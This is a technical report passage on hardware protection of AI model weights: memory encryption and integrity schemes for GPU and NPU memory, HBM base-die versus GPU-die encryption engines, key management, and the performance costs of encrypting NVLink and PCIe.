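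*SoK*, a survey of 51 designs presented by Wang, Huang and colleagues in 2026, places MGX and GuardNN, both from 2022, in this group. These designs keep a 64-bit counter on the chip for each tile of about a megabyte and need no tree. They still store an 8-byte MAC in memory for every 64 or 512 bytes, which takes 12.5% or 1.6% of capacity. MGX's title includes the phrase "near-zero overhead". sNPU, a 2024 design often grouped with these, relies on access control, and the survey counts it among the designs without memory encryption, so it does not belong here.

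*Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units*, by Lee, Na and colleagues, has the hardware manage version numbers instead, so existing software need not supply them. Each counter covers between 64 and 512 bytes of data, depending on what suits the model, and the tree covers only the memory the NPU uses. On a simulated edge chip running 14 networks, protection added 5.1% to the running time, compared with 21.5% for the CPU scheme. The smaller tree brought the largest gain. Using a fixed counter for read-only weights brought only 0.5%, so that technique may not be enough on every chip.

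| Design | Source | Simulated workloads | Slowdown with a CPU-style scheme | Slowdown with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Counters | Na and colleagues | Mixed GPU benchmarks | 20.7% with MACs in error-correction bits | 2.9% with MACs in error-correction bits, 13.9% without |
| PSSM | Yuan and colleagues | 16 GPU benchmarks | 59.2% | 16.8%, or 5.2% for encryption alone |
| SHM | Yuan and colleagues | 15 memory-intensive GPU benchmarks | 53.9% | 8.1% |
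| Plutus | Abdullah and colleagues | GPU benchmarks, including graph programs | Compared with PSSM | 16.9% more throughput than PSSM |
| Tunable protection | Lee and colleagues | 14 neural networks on an edge NPU | 21.5% | 5.1% |

The rows are not comparable, because the results depend as much on the choice of programs as on the design. In the SHM tests, SHM ran 84% faster on average than Common Counters, which implies that Common Counters lost about half the GPU's speed on those programs. The Common Counters paper reported a loss of 13.9% on a less demanding mix of programs.

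None of the GPU results is for HBM. Common Counters, PSSM and SHM target GDDR memory, whose chips sit on the circuit board, and the SHM paper states that HBM inside the package is out of an attacker's reach. HBM4 has more than 20 times the bandwidth of the simulated Volta GPU. The percentages should roughly carry over, since metadata traffic grows in proportion to data traffic, but nobody has shown this.

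### Newer designs and tests on language models

Later NPU designs mainly reduce the number of MACs. TensorTEE (2024) uses one MAC per tile. Securator (2023) keeps one 32-byte MAC per layer on the chip, and SeDA (2025) combines MACs for blocks, layers and whole models. A MAC over a whole layer takes almost no space, but the chip can only check it after reading the entire layer, so the cores may already have computed with altered data. This is tolerable for weights if the chip withholds its output until the check passes.

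Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests on language models, using models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters on a simulated NPU. Protection added 48–73% to the time before the first token and 40–45% to the time for later ones. This overhead came from converting data as it passed between the CPU and the accelerator, which protected memory in blocks of different sizes, so it isn't a measure of HBM protection overhead. A GPU that holds the whole model in HBM would have much less of this traffic.

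Some 2026 work instead builds on plaintext HBM. The LÆGIS design by Yang and Jog speeds up encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU by keeping their nonces in HBM, with an average speedup of 2.2 times in simulation. These nonces would be a new target for an attacker who could alter HBM, since a repeated nonce weakens the encryption on PCIe. Someone specifying a protected accelerator should therefore check which software features assume that HBM is safe.

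### Putting MACs in the error-correction bits

HBM carries spare bits with each access so that the controller can correct memory errors. If those bits hold the MAC instead, it arrives with the data and adds no traffic. Na and colleagues took this idea, called Synergy, from server memory, and it accounts for the difference between their 13.9% and 2.9% figures. Synergy does not suit GDDR, which stores its error-correction bits among ordinary data. According to NVIDIA figures quoted by Yuan and colleagues, this takes up 6.25% of capacity and about 20% of bandwidth.

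The number of spare bits limits how much metadata can be stored with each line. With one spare byte for every sixteen bytes of data, a 128-byte line has eight spare bytes, and a full MAC uses all of them.

The chip then loses its usual way of correcting errors. A MAC detects almost any error, but it does not show which bit is wrong. To repair a line, the controller can flip each bit in turn and recompute the MAC until it matches. A line and its MAC contain 1,088 bits, so one wrong bit takes up to 1,088 attempts, or about a microsecond at one attempt per nanosecond. Two wrong bits take up to about 590,000 attempts. Each attempt also gives a forged line another chance to pass, so repairing single-bit errors weakens a 64-bit MAC to about 54 bits, and repairing double errors weakens it to about 45. A broken wire or a failed row damages too many bits for guessing to work, so repairing it needs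 separate parity bits, which use some of the saved space.

Recent HBM generations also correct small errors inside the DRAM dies, so fewer would reach the controller. A MAC failure looks the same whether the cause is a worn cell, a Rowhammer bit flip or an attacker in the package. An operator with tens of thousands of GPUs will see hardware faults regularly and needs a rule for when a failed check counts as an attack. Stopping the GPU and erasing its keys after every failure would be safest, but a fault-prone stack could then take the machine out of service repeatedly.

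Other designs leave the error-correction bits alone. A controller can compress a line before encrypting it and put the MAC in the space saved, but weights already rounded to four bits don't compress much further.

### How much protection inference and training need

A designer can use encryption alone, add MACs, or add both MACs and freshness. Without freshness, XTS is better than counter mode, because a replayed counter can make counter mode reuse a pad. *PSSM* reports a 5.2% slowdown for encryption alone, but that figure is for counters without a tree, which leaves memory open to an active attacker. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021) also describes direct encryption, which needs no counters, as promising for GPUs and identifies the integrity tree as the hard part.

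This table gives the extra memory traffic for each choice, under the same assumptions as before. The weights have one MAC per 4 KB and one version number on the chip.

| Protection | Weights during inference | Changing data in long runs | Changing data, scattered, 90% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTS only | None | None | None |
| XTS with MACs | 0.2% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Counter mode with MACs and freshness | 0.2% | 7.1% | 13.6% |

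During inference, ensuring that the weights are fresh adds almost no overhead. The on-chip version number goes into every pad and every MAC, so ciphertext from an earlier load fails the check. If weights account for 90% of memory traffic, fully protecting all data adds about 0.9% to that traffic when the remaining data moves in long runs, and 1.5% when it is scattered. These figures are calculated for an assumed mix of traffic. The simulated GPU designs had higher overhead on less regular programs, and so would a model that keeps switching between small sets of weights.

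Most of the data that changes during inference is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each earlier token so the model need not recompute them. The software mostly appends to this cache and seldom rewrites it, which suits shared counters.

Training rewrites the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, but these writes are regular because each step updates every weight once. A chip could use the step number as the counter for a whole array, as the schedule-based designs do for tiles, and would then need no counters in memory. With one MAC per 512 bytes, the added traffic would be about 1.6% instead of 7.1%.

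If a software mistake makes a program write a line twice under the same number, the chip reuses a pad. NPU compilers control every write, but GPU programmers write their own code and can update memory in any order. On a GPU, the hardware would therefore have to detect the second write and switch that region to ordinary counters, as Common Counters and SHM do.

### What a thief gains from a replay

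A thief who only wants the weights gains nothing by replaying old weights during inference, because the GPU would compute with an earlier model and the thief would still hold ciphertext.

Replaying a counter is more useful to an attacker. GPUs fill newly allocated memory with zeros to erase what the last program left there, and the host then loads the weights into it. Encrypting a block of zeros in counter mode produces the pad itself. If someone restored the old counter between the two writes, the controller would encrypt the weights with the same pad, and anyone holding both ciphertexts could compute the weights without the key. Storing a version number on the chip or building a tree over the counters prevents this, and XTS avoids the problem because it doesn't use a pad.

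Replaying an old page table is a second way to steal the weights, because the GPU could then decrypt the model's pages for the thief's own program. With an 8-byte entry for each 2 MB page, the page tables for all 288 GB take up only about 1.1 MB. Full freshness protection for them therefore adds almost no overhead, and leaving them out to save bandwidth is a poor trade.

Replay matters more to a saboteur, who can damage the model without causing an error by putting back old weights or optimizer values during a training run. An AI company that trains on these chips therefore needs freshness protection for all memory that changes, whatever it decides for inference.

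To replay old data, an attacker must control the signals between the GPU die and the memory cells, which is harder than listening to them with a probe. The easiest place to gain that control may be the memory stack. Abdullah and colleagues point out that GPU makers buy memory from other companies, and a stack altered before assembly would already sit in the path of every read and write.

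## Choosing between the GPU memory controller and the HBM base die

The AES engines and MAC checks described so far sit on the GPU die, so the memory stacks hold only ciphertext. With HBM4, the engines and checks could instead sit on the base die at the bottom of each stack, because some manufacturers now make that die in a logic process rather than a DRAM process, which is poor at fast logic. If the engines moved there, a stack that someone had altered before assembly would hold the keys as well as the ciphertext.

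### What the memory makers have announced

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply the HBM for the leading accelerators, and their base dies now differ.

| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 4 nm, own foundry | 4 nm, own foundry |
| SK hynix | TSMC 12 nm, according to press reports | TSMC 3 nm under consideration, according to press reports |
| Micron | Not from TSMC, by implication | TSMC, process not named |

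Samsung presented its plans at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*, 2026). The SK hynix entries are less certain because TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) takes them from a Korean newspaper. The same article also cites a Samsung executive's statement that the HBM5 base die will use a 2 nm process. Micron said at Hot Chips that it would move to TSMC with HBM4E, due around 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

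HBM4E also lets a customer order its own base die. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* describes two ways to do this. The simpler one keeps the standard interface to the GPU and adds circuits behind it. The other moves the memory controller into the base die and replaces the standard interface with a private, narrower link.

Samsung wants to move the memory controller to the HBM base die. It estimates that memory controllers take up 5–10% of an accelerator's area. Its HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 mm, of which the interface to the GPU takes up more than 8 by 4 mm. The private link would need about 8.5 by 1.5 mm, roughly 60% less. Samsung says much of the base die would still be empty after adding the controller, and it proposes to fill the space with sensors, self-test circuits, connections to extra memory and eventually small processors.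 It has given no dates for these steps.

### NVIDIA's custom HBM

On 26 August 2026, NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a base die it designed that contains its own memory controller. The memory makers will build it, and NVIDIA will offer it to companies that design their own accelerators and connect them through NVLink. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first partner. NVIDIA says its future GPUs will use the same technology but doesn't say which ones.

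Published claims about which chips will use NVHBM are partly guesses, and they conflict. In *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), the market analysis firm Counterpoint Research names Amazon's Trainium4 as the first chip to use NVHBM. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*, expects NVHBM in the chips after Trainium4. NVIDIA's announcement mentions Trainium4 only in connection with NVLink. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, reports that NVIDIA's coming Feynman generation will use custom HBM. That memory may well be NVHBM, though the announcement doesn't mention Feynman. The Rubin systems now in production do not use NVHBM.

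NVIDIA claims up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, 15% less memory power, and an interface that takes up to 67% less area. NVIDIA's technical post puts the silicon this frees on the accelerator at 25% in some passages and 30% in others. Counterpoint considers only the 67% figure checkable, because it follows from the number of connections. The other claims are relative to HBM4E, which is not yet shipping in volume.

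Neither NVIDIA document mentions encryption or keys, and neither does Samsung's list of functions for the base die. The only security feature that Tom's Hardware reports for HBM4 is a refresh command that counters Rowhammer. The Tom's Hardware article *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* includes "security algorithms" among the possible uses of Micron's custom base dies, but labels the list as speculation.

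No maker or standards body appears to have announced memory encryption for HBM4, HBM4E or HBM5. Contracts for custom designs are confidential, so a customer may have ordered it without any announcement. A buyer who hears that a stack "supports encryption" should ask to see the relevant clause of the HBM standard, published by the industry body JEDEC, or the custom design's specification.

### Where the plaintext runs

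A block travels between the compute cores and the DRAM cells through the edge of the GPU die, the interposer wires, the base die, and the TSVs. Wherever the encryption engine sits on this route, the data is plaintext on the compute side of the engine and ciphertext on the DRAM side.

| Design | GPU cores | Interposer wires | Base die | TSVs and DRAM cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine at the edge of the GPU die | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
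| Engine in the base die | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext up to the engine | Ciphertext |
| Engine in the base die, with an encrypted link | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Plaintext between two engines | Ciphertext |

An encryption engine in the base die protects the memory cells but leaves the weights in plaintext on all 2,048 data wires of each stack. A vendor could truthfully describe HBM with this design as encrypted, so that description alone doesn't show that the wires are protected.

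Encrypting the link closes that gap but requires an engine at each end. The engine on the GPU die still has to keep up with the full memory bandwidth, so this design saves nothing on the GPU. The base die needs one engine to decrypt the link traffic and another to encrypt the data for storage. Every bit then goes through AES three times instead of once, which raises the power from the 40–110 W estimated earlier to 120–330 W per GPU.

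Saving two of the passes by having the base die store the link's ciphertext exactly as it arrives amounts to encrypting on the GPU die. For the GPU to decrypt the data later, the encryption would have to depend on the address and not on the order of messages.

Newer links make plaintext on the wires a greater risk. In July 2026 JEDEC published SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 with 512 data wires and no silicon interposer (Shilov, 2026, *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*). At the same bandwidth, each wire carries four times as much of the model as an HBM4 wire. NVHBM's link is also narrower than the standard one.

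Encryption can stay on the GPU die even if the memory controller moves to the HBM base die. An encryption engine needs the data, its address and perhaps a counter, all of which are available on the GPU die before a request goes to the memory stack. A GPU with NVHBM could encrypt each block as it leaves the on-chip cache and send the base die only ciphertext. The controller there would schedule, refresh and repair the memory without needing the key. A specification should therefore require that weights leave the GPU die as ciphertext, rather than require "encryption in the memory controller", which a vendor could satisfy with an engine in the stack.

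If the memory controller is in the base die, the GPU could send it encrypted requests over a private link, hiding the addresses that standard HBM leaves visible. The requests are short compared with the data, so the extra encryption engines would be small. An attacker who altered the base die could still read the addresses.

### Who would hold the keys

The two places differ on more than the wires.

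| | Engine on the GPU die | Engine in the base die |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that hold keys | One package component, the GPU | Eight stacks, and the GPU too if the link is encrypted |
| Heat | Under the cold plate | At the bottom of the stack, under the DRAM |
| Error correction | Unchanged with standard HBM | Needs redesign if the standard interface stays |
| MACs and counters | Cross the link | Stay inside the stack |
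| Computing in the base die | Not possible on encrypted data | Possible |
| Several memory suppliers | Any standard stack works | Each maker's version needs evaluation |
| Earliest use | A new GPU design | A custom HBM4E base die, or HBM5 |

If the encryption engine is on the GPU die, the GPU generates the HBM key and never sends it off the chip. The HBM stack needs no cryptographic identity, because a counterfeit or altered stack receives only ciphertext, and the GPU's MACs and freshness checks detect any tampering.

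An engine in the base die could also generate its own random key. The encrypted link is harder to set up, because the GPU must verify that it shares the link key with a genuine base die and not with a device placed between them. Each of the eight stacks would need an identity key and a certificate, and attestation would have to cover all of them. The manufacturer could instead install the keys when it assembles the package, but this adds another site that an attacker might compromise.

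With the engine in the base die, the owner of the weights would also have to trust more companies: the engine's designer, the foundry that made the die, the memory maker that stacked the DRAM on it, and everyone who handled the stack before it reached the package. NVIDIA designs the NVHBM base die itself, which reduces the need to trust another designer, but the owner must still trust the others. RAND's experts already gave states better odds of succeeding through a supplier than by attacking protected hardware, so letting more suppliers hold the keys is a poor trade.

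Using a separate key for each customer is also harder if the base die does the encryption. The GPU can identify whose program made a request, but the base die would need a label sent with each request and would have to rely on that label being correct.

### Heat, area and errors

Space is the lesser problem. The earlier estimate put the engines for all eight stacks at 6–20 mm² in a 3 nm process, or at most about 2.5 mm² per stack. In a 4 nm base die, each stack's engines would take up perhaps 1–3% of the area. In a 12 nm die with the transistor density of NVIDIA's 12 nm Volta GPU, about an eighth of Rubin's, they would need 6–20 mm², or 4–14% of a die the size of Samsung's.

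Heat matters more. Micron said at Hot Chips that the base die is the hottest layer, because it does the fastest work and sits at the bottom of the stack, with the heatsink at the top. Every DRAM layer in between makes cooling harder, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. One AES pass on the base die would add 5–14 W per stack at 3 nm efficiency, and more in an older process, compared with the 9 W that the chip-design company GUC gives for the whole interface circuit of one HBM4E stack. Link encryption would require two passes on the base die, doubling the added power. The same AES engines on the GPU die would add a few per cent to the power of a chip that already has a cold plate directly above it.

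The location of the encryption engine also affects error correction. Under XTS, decryption spreads an error in one DRAM cell over 16 bytes, which ordinary error correction cannot repair. Errors therefore have to be corrected in the ciphertext, before decryption. A controller on the GPU die can do this because it computes its check bits after encrypting. If the engine moves into a base die with the standard interface, the GPU still computes its check bits over plaintext, so the base die has to add its own error-correcting code. Counter mode doesn't spread errors, but the base die then has to manage counters.

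These errors are frequent enough to disrupt large training runs. Micron's talk cited Meta's report that HBM3 caused 17.2% of the unexpected interruptions in a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100 GPUs.

If the whole controller moves to the base die, error correction moves too and works on ciphertext again, whichever die does the encrypting. Samsung also proposes putting spare on-chip memory beside the controller on the base die to replace single faulty cells. But a GPU that encrypts its own data would lose direct use of the error-correction bits, which are the most efficient place to keep a MAC. An 8-byte MAC for every 128 bytes would have to cross the link as additional data, taking 6.25% of its bandwidth, unless the link's designer reserved room for it. NVIDIA could do this for NVHBM because it designs both ends of the link.

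Checking MACs in the base die keeps the MACs, counters and tree nodes off the interposer. This metadata still takes up space in DRAM, so this mostly saves link power. The GPU receives only a pass or fail signal from the stack, and an attacker who controls an unprotected link can fake a pass.

### Suppliers and timing

NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that all three memory makers had qualified for Vera Rubin. An encryption engine on the GPU die works with any of their stacks. Engines in base dies would come in several versions made with different processes, and each version would need its own tests for leaks through power or emissions. A single design such as NVHBM would shorten that work, but the same circuit can leak differently depending on which foundry makes it.

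A GPU designer can already license the engines, as the Synopsys and Rambus products show, but still has to fit them into a new chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* roughly estimates that a hardware change takes one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs. Older chips then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

The standard HBM4E base die is probably too far along to change. Samsung and SK hynix have both delivered samples, and volume production should start in 2027, according to the Korean newspaper report *삼성 ‘연산’ SK ‘패키징’… ‘메모리 장벽’ 넘는다* (민, 2026). SK hynix says it cannot add its new cooling blocks to any generation already in design, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026), and an encryption engine would be a deeper change. The engine would therefore probably have to go into custom HBM4E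 dies, for customers who can pay for them, or into HBM5, which forecasts in the same article place around 2029 to 2030.

### When the base die still makes sense

Someone might remove an HBM stack from a GPU and read it elsewhere. Stacks do come off packages in working order. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes buyers in China desoldering HBM from GPU packages to get around export controls, though they want the memory chips and not the data. An encryption engine in the base die would make any data left after power-off unreadable, provided that the engine lost its key when the power went. If the key were in permanent fuses, the stack would decrypt its data for whoever powered it up next. An engine on the GPU die protects against the same theft, so this threat favours the base die only when the GPU design cannot change.

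Saving GPU area is a weak reason on its own to put encryption in the HBM base die, because the engines take up only about 1% of the GPU. A small company building its first accelerator might still prefer to buy an HBM stack with tested encryption built in, if its main worry is stolen or discarded memory and a sealed enclosure protects the rest of the package.

Computing inside the stack is the strongest reason to put encryption in the base die. Samsung plans to place processors there for work that mostly moves data, and these processors cannot work on data that only the GPU can decrypt. If the processors handle weights, the base die needs a key to decrypt them, and the specification has to treat the base die like a second GPU die, with its own root of trust, attestation and tamper protection. A designer could limit the exposure by letting the base die decrypt only the data it computes on,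 such as the KV cache, and keeping the key for the weights on the GPU.

Samsung's most distant plan, zHBM, would stack the DRAM directly on top of the processor. This would eliminate the separate base die and the interposer wires between the two, so the encryption engine would go in the processor and the weights would pass up to the DRAM as ciphertext.

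## Encrypting NVLink, NVSwitch and PCIe

A frontier model does not fit on one GPU, so GPUs exchange data constantly while it runs. For inference, the server first loads the weights over PCIe. After that, the links between GPUs mostly carry activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Training adds gradients, the corrections the GPUs compute for each weight at every step.

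Someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle work out a good deal about its weights, although activations do not contain the weights themselves. Gradients reveal more. If a training run starts from known weights, someone who captures every gradient and knows the optimizer's settings can repeat the updates and arrive at the final model.

These links run through cables, backplanes and switch trays, which are much easier to reach than the inside of a package. According to NVIDIA, staff can replace a switch tray on a Vera Rubin rack while the rack keeps working. A technician therefore has a legitimate reason to handle hardware that carries traffic from all 72 GPUs.

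### The bounce buffer and its cost

On Hopper and on today's Blackwell servers, the CPU encrypts data in software and leaves the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, from which a copy engine on the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The GPU decrypts in hardware, so the CPU is the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB/s on a server with eight B200s. Each GPU's secure session ran on a single CPU core, which could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 of them the speed of copies to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. Elsewhere, the paper reports 3.5 GB/s with encryption and 51.6 GB/s without it, and the 3.5 GB/s figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier 10 GB/s.

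Yang and Jog measured a much lower speed, 1.3 GB/s, with unified virtual memory, a feature that lets a GPU program use more memory than the GPU has by moving pages on demand. When the program touches a page that is still in CPU memory, the GPU raises a fault. By default, the driver collects up to 256 faults before it encrypts and sends the pages.

Part of the problem is that the driver uses the Linux kernel's encryption functions, which do not run in parallel. The CPU and GPU must also agree on a nonce for each 4 KB page, and the nonce depends on the order in which the GPU requests pages. The CPU therefore can't encrypt pages in advance, even though the driver thread is often idle, waiting for faults. In one image-recognition network with aggressive prefetching, encryption took more than 70% of the driver's handling time.

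| Path to a B200 | Speed | Time to fill 183 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted PCIe | 51.6 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| Bounce buffer, higher figure | 10 GB/s | 18 seconds |
| Bounce buffer, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 52 seconds |
| Pages moved on demand | 1.3 GB/s | 2 minutes 21 seconds |

Even the slowest of these is tolerable for a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks. The bottleneck matters when a service keeps part of the model or the KV cache in CPU memory and fetches it while users wait.

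### Moving encryption into the PCIe ports

The PCIe standard now includes integrity and data encryption (IDE), which uses AES-GCM engines in the ports at both ends of the link to encrypt each packet and add a MAC, so the CPU cores no longer have to. IDE can protect each link separately, in which case any PCIe switch along the way decrypts the packets. It can also protect the whole route between two devices, but packet headers then stay readable because switches need them for routing.

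With IDE alone, the CPU still has to encrypt data in software, because IDE protects the wires but the host can still read the shared bounce buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) removes the buffer by letting a confidential virtual machine verify a device's identity and settings and then give the device direct access to the virtual machine's private memory. The data no longer needs an extra copy or software encryption. The command queues, whose pointers Gu and colleagues found exposed on the H100, could also move into private memory.

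TDISP was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. NVIDIA lists both IDE and TDISP for Vera Rubin, but there the main path between CPU and GPU is NVLink-C2C, a direct link between the chips, rather than PCIe. NVIDIA says it encrypts this link too. The link carries 1.8 TB/s between each Vera CPU and its two GPUs. At 10 GB/s per core, encrypting that traffic in software would take about 180 CPU cores, and a Vera has 88, so the encryption has to be in hardware.

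The fast link also makes it attractive to keep more data outside HBM. Programs can treat Vera's memory and HBM as one pool, and NVIDIA suggests moving KV caches to the CPU side. Vera's memory is on replaceable modules, and the attacks on server memory described earlier all began at a module's connector. A buyer should therefore ask how Vera encrypts this memory and whether the encryption is deterministic.

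### Whether the switch sees plaintext

NVLink traffic passes through NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips. Hopper sends this traffic in plaintext, Blackwell encrypts it among up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA claims encryption across the whole Rubin rack. The protection also depends on where the data is decrypted. With hop-by-hop encryption, each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next link, whereas with end-to-end encryption, only the receiving GPU can decrypt it.

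The lack of multicast in confidential mode is only weak evidence that Blackwell uses end-to-end encryption. In multicast, a GPU sends data once and the switch copies it to several others. If each pair of GPUs had its own key, a switch without the keys could not turn one ciphertext into several. But the *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists multicast as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where the switch carries plaintext, so the restriction must have another cause there.

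In-network reduction raises the same issue more sharply. In an all-reduce, every GPU holds a partial result and needs the sum of all of them. NVIDIA's switches can do part of the adding, using a technology called SHARP. NVIDIA says this reduces all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and can speed up models split across GPUs by up to 20%.

A switch can't add AES-encrypted numbers. Petrie and Aarne (2025) conclude in *Part II* of the hardware-guarantees report cited earlier that switches would have to decrypt the data, do the calculation and encrypt the result. Each switch would then need keys, attestation and protection against tampering, much as a GPU does.

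Masking avoids this for whole numbers. Suppose three GPUs hold 5, 7 and 9. Each adds a secret pad to its number, wrapping around at 2³², and the switch adds the three masked numbers without learning the originals. A receiver that can compute the pads subtracts their total and gets 21. This doesn't carry over directly to the floating-point formats that training uses, because they round. Ordinary MACs on the masked numbers also can't verify their sum, so the receivers could not tell whether someone had altered a number on the way.

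NVIDIA advertises in-network reduction and NVLink encryption for the same rack. If both work at once with AES-GCM, the switches handle plaintext. If they do not, a customer who turns on encryption loses some of the advertised speed. Buyers need NVIDIA to state which is true for each operation.

### Engines for the links

NVIDIA originally listed Rubin's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack. It now lists 3 TB/s and 216 TB/s, and TechRadar traces the cut to the same unannounced edit that reduced the HBM figure. These figures count both directions, which is the right measure here because a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. At 24 GB/s per AES pipeline, each Rubin GPU needs far fewer pipelines for its links than for its memory.

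| Connection | Bandwidth per GPU | AES pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 256 GB/s | 11 |
| Network between racks | 450 GB/s | 19 |
| NVLink-C2C, half of a CPU's link | 900 GB/s | 38 |
| NVLink | 3 TB/s | 125 |
| HBM4, for comparison | 19.2 TB/s | 800 |

Across the rack, encrypting NVLink takes 9,000 pipelines on the GPUs, or 10,800 at the older speed. Hop-by-hop encryption would double this, because each of the rack's 36 switch chips carries 6 TB/s and would need 250 pipelines. Based on the earlier power estimate for HBM engines, NVLink encryption would draw about 6 to 17 W per GPU, plus perhaps half as much again for the MACs. That is around 1% of the chip's power limit.

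Petrie and Aarne use the same method as for HBM to estimate the computing power needed to encrypt the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic. At 75 operations per byte, encryption takes 3.4% of the chip's peak rate of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which they round to 3%. They estimate 0.5% for PCIe, which matches a bandwidth of 128 GB/s, although the printed formula repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake.

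This estimate is probably too high for dedicated circuits, for the reasons given earlier about their HBM figure, but too low for software running on the GPU. The H100 reaches that operation rate only when multiplying matrices, and AES depends on table lookups and bit shuffling, which the matrix units can't do. The same calculation gives 1.3% for Rubin, because its computing power has grown faster than its link bandwidth.

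### Measured slowdowns in inference

The published tests show losses from nearly zero to almost 40%. Unless the table says otherwise, the software included fixes for confidential computing.

| Test | Model and GPUs | Tokens in / out | Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 1,024 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 8,192 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 1.0–3.6% |
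| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3.5-397B, eight B200s | 4,000 to 32,000 / 256 | 32 | 11.1%, falling to 1.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 / 256 | 32 | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | 1,024 / 256 | 1 to 32 | None measurable |
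| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, software without the fixes | Not stated | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |

The serving software causes the worst slowdown. It normally copies each finished token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for that copy. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss.

Launching work on the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, because commands cross an encrypted channel. Starting one program took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.45 without confidential mode. In a test by Asad and Grunseid that launched 181 small programs for each step of text generation, confidential mode made the test 2.41 times slower. When they recorded the whole step as a single launch, the slowdown was 4%. Real serving software falls in between, and larger batches spread the fixed delay over more work.

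With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduced copy-engine bandwidth by about 11% and the bandwidth of transfers by the compute cores by 18%. For the all-reduce, the paper reports a 10% loss, but its measurements, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, give 16%. The median delay for a small write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

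The bandwidth loss may come from the MACs rather than a shortage of AES engines. A 16-byte MAC on every 128 bytes of data would take up 11.1% of the link, close to what the copy engines lost. The match could be a coincidence, but if the MACs are the cause, sending more data with each MAC would recover most of the lost bandwidth.

The loss a user notices depends on the traffic. Reading the prompt involves large all-reduces that wait on NVLink, while generating each further token sends much less data, so the loss fell with longer answers, from 14.4% at 256 output tokens to a few per cent at 2,048. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

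NVIDIA and Asad and Grunseid both tested Qwen3.5-397B with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 32 requests at once. NVIDIA found a loss of 1.0%, and Asad and Grunseid found 8.3%. Both numbers can be right, because NVIDIA's test used newer GPUs and answers four times as long, and Asad and Grunseid had switched off two software features to isolate the effect of the fixes. A buyer should ask for a test with prompts and answers as long as its own users', repeated several times, since single runs of one MiniMax setting gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%.

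### Training

Encryption slows training more than inference because training sends large messages between GPUs at every step. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, and 11% longer for a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its weights). They summarise the slowdown as 10–13%, but that range leaves out their result for 8-bit training of the 41-billion-parameter model, which took 24% longer.

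All of these runs stayed inside one server. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs, and much of its traffic goes through network cards. On an ordinary server, the network card reads HBM directly through GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA's guide lists as unsupported in confidential mode. Data for a GPU in another server instead goes through both servers' CPUs, by way of the bounce buffers. At 10 GB/s, this path would give a Rubin GPU less than a twentieth of its network bandwidth in each direction.

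TDISP should remove this obstacle if the GPU, network card and CPU all support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-unencrypted performance at the scale of a Vera Rubin rack. Eight-GPU results on Blackwell can't confirm or refute that, or show how much performance a run across many racks would lose. A company that plans to train on encrypted links should measure a full training step before it commits to a cluster.

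### Keys and counters for thousands of GPUs

The way keys are assigned determines which traffic an attacker exposes by breaking into one chip. The table assumes a 72-GPU rack in which every GPU connects to all 36 switch chips.

| Keys | Number in the rack | What one compromised chip exposes |
|---|---|---|
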